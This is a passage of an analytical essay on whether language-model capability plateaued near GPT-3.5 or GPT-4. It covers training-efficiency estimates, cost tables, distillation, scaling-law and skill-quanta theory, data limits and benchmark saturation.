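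In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together they had the same effect as using 7.9 times as much compute, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

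The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This gain grew with scale, as the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that efficiency had risen by a factor of 3,360 in total, or about 2.1 per year. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for 88 per cent of that rise on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is bold, because their largest model had 29 million parameters.

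If this account is right, the historical rate may not predict how fast the compute needed to reach GPT-3.5's level will fall. GPT-3.5 was already a transformer, so switching to transformers cannot reduce that compute again. Further savings have to come from newer ideas or better data. Small developers may also save less than large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, because the most valuable innovations help most at large scale.

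Another dispute is about the formula of Ho and colleagues, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. This is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower. The objection matters for catching up because an efficient method doesn't lower rivals' costs if one company keeps it secret.

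Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided the problem by using only publicly available methods and data. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. That is a third of the reduction that multiplying the two separate factors would give.

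Patel and Han's result supports Beren Millidge's argument, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data. But their largest run used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text, and that some newer recipes only help at a larger scale. They also left out synthetic data, which is text written by other models.

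Anson Ho now thinks that progress is much faster than he estimated in 2024. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his best guess is that training gets 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. This guess includes the training after pretraining, which his earlier estimate and Patel and Han's experiments left out. He admits that it might change from one day to the next. At that rate, training would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a gain he finds hard to explain by the differences between the two designs.

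The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the gain in efficiency is about 3. But if the company uses the new methods at the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, and the gain is 2.5. A follower trying to reach an old level with less compute is in the second situation, so the rates that leading companies report for their newest models may overstate how much compute it saves.

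### What the two levels cost now

These rates give a rough estimate of the cost of reaching GPT-3.5's level today. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-3.5, so it is easier to start from Mixtral, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Mixtral had the same score as GPT-3.5 Turbo on Epoch AI's index in December 2023.

Willison's estimate of what Microsoft's Phi-2 cost to train works out at $1.09 per chip per hour. Each chip, an Nvidia A100, can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. At that rate, Mixtral's training would have cost about $2 million.

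Three years contain 4.3 halvings at the rate of Ho and colleagues, which reduces the compute 19.5-fold, to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Cheaper chips reduce the cost another 3.3-fold. Together they bring it down 64-fold, to about $31,000 in December 2026. With the slow end of both original intervals the answer is $140,000, and with the fast end it is $1,700. (With the newer and wider interval for efficiency, the low end would be less than two dollars, so the fastest rates cannot be taken seriously over three years.)

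Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $52 million at the same price. The table shows what each level would cost in December 2026 at the rates of progress given by Patel and Han (1.57 times a year), Gundlach and colleagues (2.1), Ho and colleagues (2.7) and Epoch AI (10).

| Efficiency gain per year | Saving in compute over three years | Cost of GPT-3.5's level | Cost of GPT-4's level |
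|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 3.9-fold | $156,000 | $4.1 million |
| 2.1 times | 9.3-fold | $65,000 | $1.7 million |
| 2.7 times | 19.5-fold | $31,000 | $810,000 |
| 10 times | 1,000-fold | $600 | $16,000 |

These figures cover only the final training run and exclude staff, data and failed experiments. The bottom row is hard to believe because it implies that a developer could match GPT-3.5 with less than a three-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3, its weaker predecessor.

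The calculation behind the table assumes that the compute needed for every level falls at the same rate, so we need real models to see whether GPT-3.5's level is special. Microsoft's Phi-4 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and outscored it with 23 times less compute, so the compute needed for GPT-4's level halved about every 4.6 months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, scored more than ten points above GPT-4 with about as much compute as GPT-3, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 70 times less than GPT-4 used 29 months earlier, or a halving every 4.7 months.

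Both rates are near the fast end of the original estimate by Ho and colleagues. They probably overstate the typical saving, since these two models are unusually efficient for their time. The companies that made them also had access to the strongest models, so a newcomer might not have matched that efficiency. Even so, training gpt-oss-20b would have cost about $390,000 at the chip prices of the time. By that estimate, GPT-4's level was cheaper to reach in August 2025 than GPT-3.5's was in December 2023.

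Epoch AI's list has no recent models near GPT-3.5's level, so we can't make an equally good comparison there. But GPT-4's level became cheap as well, which is enough to undermine the argument from cheapness.

### What it costs to use such a model

The price of using a model has fallen similarly. By a common rule of thumb, the price of a fixed level of ability falls by 90 per cent a year. If that held for the three years since December 2023, a million tokens of output would now cost a fifth of a cent at GPT-3.5's level, down from $2, and three cents at GPT-4 Turbo's, down from $30. Developers rarely sell models that weak any more, so these figures are rough indications rather than actual prices.

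Much of the fall comes from smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. It therefore needs about a tenth as many operations per token as Yi-34B, the best small model of 2023, and it scores far higher. gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters in all, is also well past GPT-3.5's level, and even smaller models that the index leaves out may well reach that level.

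### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which uses a stronger model, called the teacher, to help train a new one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, as an early example. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT. This comparison overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, but a follower who can use an existing teacher does not have to repeat that training.

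The mathematics of distillation gives a reason to expect a student to stop at its teacher's level. Suppose the teacher gives each possible next token *x* a probability *p*(*x*), and the student gives it *q*(*x*). In the simplest kind of distillation, training minimises the loss −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p* for every token. A student that learns perfectly therefore copies its teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

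Early attempts to copy ChatGPT fell well short of it. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers, a method called distillation, copied its style more than its ability. One explanation is that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, and later training as the stage that lets it use that knowledge. A weak model can pick up a confident tone and a tidy layout from a modest number of examples, but those examples contain only a tiny part of what ChatGPT learned in pretraining. The 2023 finding counts against distillation as a full explanation of why rivals bunched near GPT-3.5 that year.

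Reasoning models produce more useful training material for a student model because their worked solutions show the steps between a question and its answer. The student can learn a method as well as a result. For mathematics and code, a developer can also check the final answers and discard solutions with wrong ones before training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a set of small models that it had trained on solutions from its reasoning model R1.

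Checking the teacher's solutions can allow a student to outperform its teacher. Suppose the teacher has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem of a certain kind. If it makes ten independent attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. A student trained only on the correct solutions may learn to solve most of these problems at the first attempt, but it gains nothing from problems the teacher never solves. A student can also outperform its teacher by learning from several teachers with different strengths, or by practising afterwards on tasks whose answers can be checked.

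Distillation is not a reliable way to advance the frontier. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets others match the best existing model with less compute, but does not let them get more ability out of 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation still plays some role near the frontier, and Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. How capable a distilled model can become depends mainly on the best teacher model available, so the limit rises whenever a better model comes out. Distillation therefore helps explain why open models have stayed within about a year of the leaders, but gives no reason to expect them to stop at GPT-3.5's level.

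### Could better methods only make GPT-4's level cheaper?

At the end of 2024, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, turned falling costs into an argument for a plateau at GPT-4's level. It runs as follows:

1. Scaling laws describe what happens when developers enlarge a model and its data while keeping the same training method. A better method can also improve a model without making it any larger.
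2. Better methods had done this. By late 2024, models with about 70 billion parameters, such as versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, were at least as good as the original GPT-4, which was much larger. Ruthenis believed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about that size too.
3. Developers presumably used the same methods on their largest models. A new model of GPT-4's size should therefore perform like a model ten times larger trained with the methods of early 2023.
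4. But the best models of late 2024, leaving aside reasoning models, were only moderately better than GPT-4. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been far bigger.
5. Another tenfold increase in size should therefore bring no more than this modest improvement, and probably less.

He concluded that every known way of making models more capable had plateaued, except reasoning models. Developers could match GPT-4 more cheaply in many ways, but could not get far beyond it.

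Ruthenis saw one other possibility, that the small models owed their ability to distillation from larger ones. In that case, nobody could yet do the same for a model of GPT-4's size, because there was no stronger model to distill from. But then only larger training runs, not the new methods, would advance the frontier, and according to press reports, OpenAI's attempt at such a run, called Orion, had been a disappointment.

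He found further support in DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly cost $5.5 million to train, compared with about $100 million for GPT-4. It would be a strange coincidence for two companies to produce equally good models with very different budgets and methods of very different efficiency. The result would be less surprising if pretraining levels off at that level whatever a developer does.

Vladimir Nesov, who closely follows AI companies' compute budgets, replied that the argument confuses two kinds of efficiency. A method is more compute-efficient if it reaches the same loss on the same kind of data with less compute, given the best balance of model size and data. Many of the small models of 2024 were overtrained, meaning they used more data for their size than that balance. Much of their strength came from this very long training, so one can infer little from it about how good a large model could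 be for a given amount of compute. On this view, the third step does not follow from the second.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute support him on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whatever its size, the model probably took slightly more compute to train than GPT-4, so it is not evidence that developers had learned to reach GPT-4's level with far less training. Phi-4 is better evidence for Ruthenis, since its training compute was much lower. But Phi-4 was trained partly on text generated by other models, so it may only be an example of the workaround he had described.

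Nesov also thought that nobody had yet released a model that could test the conclusion. He guessed that since GPT-4, methods had become about three times as efficient and the largest comparable models had used about three times as much compute, a ninefold increase in all. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute alone had increased 67-fold. Because returns to compute are roughly logarithmic, a ninefold increase is only about half as large a step. He expected training runs with 250 times GPT-4's compute in 2026 or 2027, and considered it too early to judge before then.

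He attributed the DeepSeek coincidence to selection. DeepSeek had released weaker models before V3, but they drew less attention because they did not match the leaders. He said the difference in cost was mostly due to newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic. He estimated that with the same hardware and number format, an optimally balanced version of V3 would have cost about a third as much as GPT-4, rather than the twentieth that the published figures suggest.

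Later events contradicted the fifth step and the conclusion. The best evidence is pretraining loss, because it leaves out the reasoning that Ruthenis had exempted from his argument. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. The loss fell nearly twice as much after GPT-4 as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic's loss had also kept falling.

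Ruthenis was closer to the truth about the period he was describing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. But Ruthenis was wrong to infer that pretraining could bring little further improvement.

It is still unclear whether better methods or more compute got OpenAI past that level. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once with much more compute. That would fit Nesov's view that the real test had not yet taken place, and would leave open Ruthenis's narrower claim that better methods without larger training runs mostly make old levels cheaper to reach. To settle that, outsiders would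 need to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which Raschka has asked for.

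## Why further gains might cost more

Improving a language model's predictions takes steadily more resources, but this alone does not produce a plateau. Someone who believes in a plateau also has to explain why progress past a certain level takes markedly more.

### Diminishing returns without a bend

The scaling law for compute usually includes a term for the loss that no amount of training can remove:

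*L*(*C*) = *E* + *k* · *C*^(−*a*)

*L* is the pretraining loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure of the next word in a novel, even after reading everything else ever written. The rest, *k* · *C*^(−*a*), is the reducible loss. The constant *k* is its size at one unit of compute, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly it falls as compute grows.

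Lowering the reducible loss to a fraction *r* of its current value takes *r*^(−1/*a*) times the compute. If *a* is 0.05, a 10 per cent cut takes (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8 times, the compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million times. Each further reduction of the same size also multiplies the compute by a larger factor. Going from a reducible loss of 1 to 0.9 takes about 8 times the compute, and the next steps, to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, multiply it again by about 11, 14, 22 and 38.

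The value 0.05 is illustrative but realistic. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how loss falls with the number of parameters in Pythia, a public family of language models, and found an exponent of 0.083. This is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020. The exponent for compute should be lower, because part of any extra compute has to be used to train on more text. If the model and its text grow in equal proportion, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the parameters, so an exponent of 0.083 for parameters becomes about 0.04 for compute.

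These returns diminish steeply, but in the same way at every level. Taking logarithms gives ln(*L* − *E*) = ln *k* − *a* ln *C*, a straight line with slope −*a*. Whether a developer is at the level of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, cutting *L* − *E* by another 10 per cent takes 8 times the compute it used to get there.

The curve can still appear to have an elbow, but the elbow's position depends only on where the chart begins and ends. Suppose a chart with linear axes runs from 1 to 100 units of compute. The reducible loss falls from 1 to 0.79, and more than half of that fall happens in the first tenth of the chart, so the curve seems to drop and then level off. A chart from 100 to 10,000 units has exactly the same shape, with the apparent elbow at 100 times as much compute.

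The curve would really bend if the exponent changed. If *a* fell from 0.05 to 0.01 at GPT-3.5's level, the next 10 per cent cut in reducible loss would take about 38,000 times the compute instead of 8 times. The curve would also bend if the reducible loss had almost run out, leaving little but *E*. But OpenAI's later models have clearly lower losses than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same text, so neither of those two was at the floor.

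The formula describes loss, though, not the ability that the hypothesis is about. Ability could plateau while loss fell smoothly, if models learned many useful skills first and then little of use for a long time. How likely this is depends on what models learn as their loss falls.

### Skills in order of use

Michaud and colleagues at MIT proposed a theory of why further gains might be harder to achieve. They suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some quanta, such as knowing where a sentence should end, are useful far more often than others, such as knowing the capital of Burkina Faso. A model lowers its loss fastest by learning the most-used quanta first, so a larger model with more training learns the same quanta as a smaller one, plus more of the rarely used ones.

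They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law. If *k* is now a skill's rank, from most used to least used, the chance that it helps with a randomly chosen prediction is proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1), where *α* is a positive constant. For a model that has learned the first *n* skills, the reducible loss comes from the skills it still lacks and is proportional to *n*^(−*α*), which is also a power law. The theory therefore explains the smooth scaling curve as the sum of many small, sudden steps.

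For example, if *α* = 1, the frequencies of the skills are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. In one version of the theory, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model learns a skill once its training text contains a fixed number of examples that use it. A skill that is a quarter as common then takes four times as much text to learn.

| Skills learned | Text needed | Predictions that need a skill the model lacks |
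|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 39% |
| 2 | 4 units | 24% |
| 4 | 16 units | 13% |
| 8 | 64 units | 7% |
| 16 | 256 units | 4% |

Doubling the number of skills takes four times as much text and, after the first few doublings, removes nearly half of the remaining errors. Each doubling helps much less with real language. If *α* is 0.083, as the Pythia models suggest, halving the reducible loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

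Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a small network had to work out whether a particular three of 100 binary digits contained an odd number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. The networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. The error on any one puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly, but the average error fell smoothly. Overall progress can therefore be steady even when performance on one task stays flat for a long time.

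### What would produce a real plateau

On this theory, a natural plateau requires a gap in the frequencies, meaning a sharp drop from common skills to much rarer ones. Suppose every skill in the example from the ninth onwards were 100 times rarer. A model would still learn the first eight skills from 64 units of text, but the ninth would take 8,100 units instead of 81. All developers with between 64 and 8,100 units would end up with the same eight skills. This matches the hypothesis, because many developers would reach the same level with little text and need more than 100 times as much for the next gain. Beyond the gap, each doubling of skills would again take about four times the text.

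A gap like this would produce a flat stretch in the scaling curve, because more text would not reduce the loss until the model had crossed the gap. A straight scaling curve on a logarithmic chart is therefore evidence against a gap in the range it covers.

Direct evidence about the frequencies is thin. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model and sorted them into groups that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. One group, for example, contained predictions that continued a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory implied −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and some of their curves were not clean power laws. The model also had only 19 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about which skills GPT-3.5 had or lacked.

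Models could still reach a plateau in usefulness while their loss kept falling, because loss weights skills by how often text uses them, and people value skills for other reasons. The ability to prove a theorem, or to fix a bug that spans twenty files of code, may affect very few predictions. A plateau could occur if some of the skills people care about came early in the ranking and others much later, with thousands of obscure facts in between. Michaud and colleagues expect something similar of individual benchmarks, where scores should jump if the necessary skills are close together in the ranking and rise gradually if they are far apart.

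This could well explain a plateau on one kind of task. It is a less plausible explanation for a plateau in general ability. Writing verse, answering medical questions and programming depend on many different skills, and it would be a coincidence if the useful skills in every field ran out at the same rank.

The theory itself may also be wrong. Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that models learn everything in discrete pieces, because predictions of most tokens improve gradually with scale. They also treat skills as independent, though some probably build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training.

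### Do all models learn in the same order?

If models learn skills in a fixed order, two models with the same loss should have similar abilities even if one is much larger. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, using six of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. They compared copies saved at different points in training and expressed loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

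At equal perplexity, large and small models made similar predictions. They also did about equally well on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on certain tokens, so had the larger models. But the smaller models were still improving on tokens where the largest model had stopped. The larger models thus seemed to go through the same stages as the smaller ones and then go further.

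Xia and colleagues found texts that broke this pattern. Using the 125-million- and 30-billion-parameter models together, they generated passages that the smaller model rated as more probable than the larger one did. These were grammatical but made little sense, like one that began "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great". Early in training, every model gave such passages a rising probability. That probability later fell in the larger models but not in the smallest, so only small models showed a kind of plateau.

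The OPT models share their data and training procedure, and Xia and colleagues warned that the match might be looser between models from different developers. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) later compared a wider range of models in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined more than 1,400 saved copies of models with three network designs and two training sets. In all the models, predictions came to match the frequencies of single words and short word sequences first, and those of longer sequences later in training.

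In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models on 91 tasks with clear answers, such as copying a word, giving a country's capital, or translating a word and then putting it in capitals. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers recorded when each model first got 80 per cent of a task right. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.87 between Crystal, whose training text leaned towards code, and Amber, whose text was mostly ordinary language.

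Liu and colleagues also found some dependence between skills. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than the simpler tasks that made it up. But different models learn tasks in a consistent order only if a task counts as learned at a fixed score, such as 80 per cent. If the threshold is instead a fraction of each model's own best score, the correlations between models drop substantially.

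A shared order of learning helps explain why different companies' models turned out similar. Models trained on similar text to a similar loss would learn similar skills, much as James Betker argued. Kaplan also considers loss a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a fixed order does not make the next skill harder to learn. These tasks are also simple enough for quite small models to learn, so they are weak evidence about the abilities that separated GPT-4 from GPT-3.5.

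*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes the closest thing to a natural plateau in this research. It followed four OLMo-2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, as they learned to compare two entities by some quantity. All four began with the same shortcuts, relying first on how frequent the entities were and then on their position. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never got past these shortcuts. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the correct method after a trillion tokens of text, and the 32-billion-parameter model after 400 billion. But this plateau was in a single skill, and making the model larger was enough to get past it.

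### The ceiling of human writing

Another argument is that the plateau is near human ability. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what people write. If it learns this perfectly, it will write as people do, with their knowledge and their mistakes, and more training of the same kind will not make it better. Progress should be fast while there is still human skill to copy, and then stop.

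Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that, in a simplified setting, pure imitation brings a model to the level of the average contributor to its training text. Suppose that *m* experts contribute equally to the text, and that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). A model that minimises its loss perfectly gives each answer the average of these probabilities, (1/*m*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). If each answer earns a fixed reward, the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which is below that of the best expert unless they are all equally good.

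The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. Real text usually contains clues about its author. A model that has read half a page of a physics journal can predict what a physicist would write next, instead of averaging over everyone on the internet. The ceiling for a real model is therefore probably closer to the level of specialists.

One reply to the ceiling argument is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Michaud and colleagues note that a model needs to do arithmetic to continue "2534 + 7261 =", and must know a good deal of physics to predict a conversation between two physicists. In some cases the model would need more ability than the author had. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" can start with the two primes and multiply them, but a model that has read only "8,633 =" must find the factors. Scientists who report an experiment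 already know the result, while a model has to predict it from the description of the method. A model with only human abilities therefore cannot reach the lowest possible loss.

This reply shows that the training goal does not impose the ceiling, but it does not show that real training will get past it. An ability can lower the loss and still take more compute to learn than anyone will ever have. For example, if models learn skills in order of how often they help with prediction, they will learn to factorise large numbers very late, because few predictions depend on it.

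The other reply is that a model can do better than the people it learned from by combining their choices. Developers can make a model favour its likelier words by lowering a setting called the temperature, *τ*, which in its usual form raises each learned probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose every chess player finds the best move in some position 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks one of four bad moves with equal probability. A model that imitates them perfectly does the same at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it finds the best move 90 per cent of the time, because before rescaling the best move gets 0.6², or 0.36, and the four bad moves get only 0.1², or 0.01, each. Near zero it almost always finds the best move.

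This amounts to a majority vote among the players, so one player's odd mistakes have little effect. The vote fails when most players make the same mistake, because the model then makes it every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with small chess models that learned to predict the next move from written records of games on the website Lichess. The models were given no board or rules. Each model learned only from games between players below a certain rating, then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better.

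So an imitator can beat its sources. But the gain shrank from about 500 points to 200 and then to nothing as the players got better. Zhang and colleagues connect this to a lack of variety in the data, because a vote helps only when the voters make different mistakes. These results are equally consistent with no limit and with a limit somewhat above the ability of the people in the data.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can combine what people know. In skill denoising, the model cancels out people's mistakes. In skill selection, it draws on whichever expert is good at the question. In skill generalization, it uses what different experts know to answer questions that none of them could. Selection would make a model broader than any one person, as good as a lawyer at law and as good as a programmer at code, but no better than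 either. Only generalization could take it beyond all of its sources on a hard problem, and Abreu and colleagues studied it with simulated experts rather than with human writing.

### Running out of text

The quantity of human writing might limit progress even if its quality does not. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives such a limit from the theory of Michaud and colleagues. A model's size and the amount of distinct text it trains on together limit how many skills it can learn, and repeating text does not add new rare skills. In the example above, a developer with only 64 units of text could not get a model of any size to learn the ninth skill. Every developer who used the same text would reach the same limit.

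To find out how far away this limit is, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text. They estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, each with around 7,000 bytes of text, and that a token takes up 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in these figures, they reach a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of web text without harming performance, but training on the same text several times can be worth as much as having three to five times more of it. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens.

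The largest training sets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years, which is how large Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock of human text to be by then. Their median date for using up the stock is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Overtrained models would use it up slightly sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still cites this range, and reports that some leading researchers believe good human text has already run out.

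There is no sign yet that this has stopped progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss, measured on the company's own code, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

Developers can get more out of the available data. Villalobos and colleagues cite research which found that repeating text and adding more code can each make up for losing as much as three quarters of the text. They also estimate that the web's images and videos amount to another 1,650 trillion tokens, though it is unclear how much these would teach a model about reasoning or writing. Patel and Han found that better data had reduced the compute needed by more than better model designs had. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks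 with almost 90 times fewer parameters because its developers carefully pruned the training data and removed duplicates.

Synthetic data could in principle remove the limit on training data, because models can write as much text as anyone is willing to pay for, but the evidence so far is mixed. Early research found that models could get much worse when synthetic text replaced real text in their training data. Later work found that keeping the real text prevents this decline, but that adding synthetic text does not necessarily improve the models. Stanford HAI reports that mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, though the final model is no better than one trained on real text. Training on synthetic text alone has worked mainly for small models and narrow tasks.

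Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model trained partly on synthetic text, performs well for its size. But a company at the frontier has no stronger model to generate its training text, so the value of synthetic data for pretraining the best models is still uncertain.

### Where each theory puts the plateau

The scaling law predicts no plateau at any level. The skill-frequency theory allows one wherever the frequencies have a gap, but nobody has shown a gap near GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

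A shortage of text would cause a plateau at a fairly definite level. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 400 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, if the developer balances the model's size against its data. That is roughly 2,400 times the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. If *a* is 0.05, a model trained with that much compute would have a reducible loss about a third lower than GPT-4's, even with no improvement in methods.

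The models at the supposed plateaus were far below this limit. Since training takes about 6*ND* operations, Yi-34B, which scored close to GPT-3.5 Turbo, must have trained on about 3 trillion tokens, or 1 per cent of the effective stock. Llama 3.1-405B, which scored slightly above GPT-4, trained on about 16 trillion, or 5 per cent. Without the allowance for repeated text, even the larger figure is at most about a quarter of the stock. Some companies may have had trouble getting good data, but a worldwide shortage of text did not keep their models at either level.

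The level of the human-text ceiling is harder to predict, because it depends on whose writing the model imitates and how well it combines different authors. The theory fits GPT-4's MMLU result rather well, since GPT-4 scored just below human experts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored well below them. In early 2024 it was reasonable to suspect that models would stop improving near GPT-4's level. But GPT-4 Turbo completed only 15 per cent of WebArena's tasks, which involve ordinary websites, and a ceiling at human ability cannot explain a plateau so far below that ability. At most, then, the theory predicts a plateau near GPT-4's level on exams of written knowledge. None of the theories predicts one at GPT-3.5's level.

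## How benchmarks can make progress look flat

A model's test scores level off as they near the maximum, even when its ability keeps rising at the same rate. Much of the case for a plateau comes from charts of scores that climb steeply and then level off, so that evidence can be misleading.

### Why scores bend

A typical test has a few easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between. When a model improves, it starts to answer the questions whose difficulty lies between its old ability and its new one. It gains many correct answers in the middle of the range and few near the top, so a chart of score against ability looks like a flattened S.

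Researchers usually describe this S with the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability *C* equals the test's difficulty *D* scores 50 per cent. If its ability then rises by one unit at a time, it scores 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. The gains are 23, 15, 7 and 3 points, so progress seems almost to stop, even though ability rose by the same amount each time.

Converting scores to log-odds removes the bend. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. In this example they go from 1 to 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55. Each step multiplies the odds by *e*, so their natural logarithm, the log-odds, rises by exactly 1.

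The same conversion works on real scores. Tunguz, a technology investor, listed the MMLU scores of four OpenAI models and predicted that scores would soon level off. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that only guesses gets about 25 per cent. To correct for guessing, the table subtracts 25 from each score and divides by 75, then converts the result to log-odds.

| Model | Released | MMLU score | Corrected for guessing | Log-odds | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
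|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 32.4% | 9.9% | −2.21 | | |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 53.9% | 38.5% | −0.47 | 21.5 | 1.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 0.41 | 16.1 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 81.9% | 1.51 | 16.4 | 1.10 |

The last two gains are almost equal in points, but in log-odds the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is a quarter larger than the step before it. It also took OpenAI 12 months, while the earlier step took 21. Progress on this test therefore did not get harder at GPT-3.5's level.

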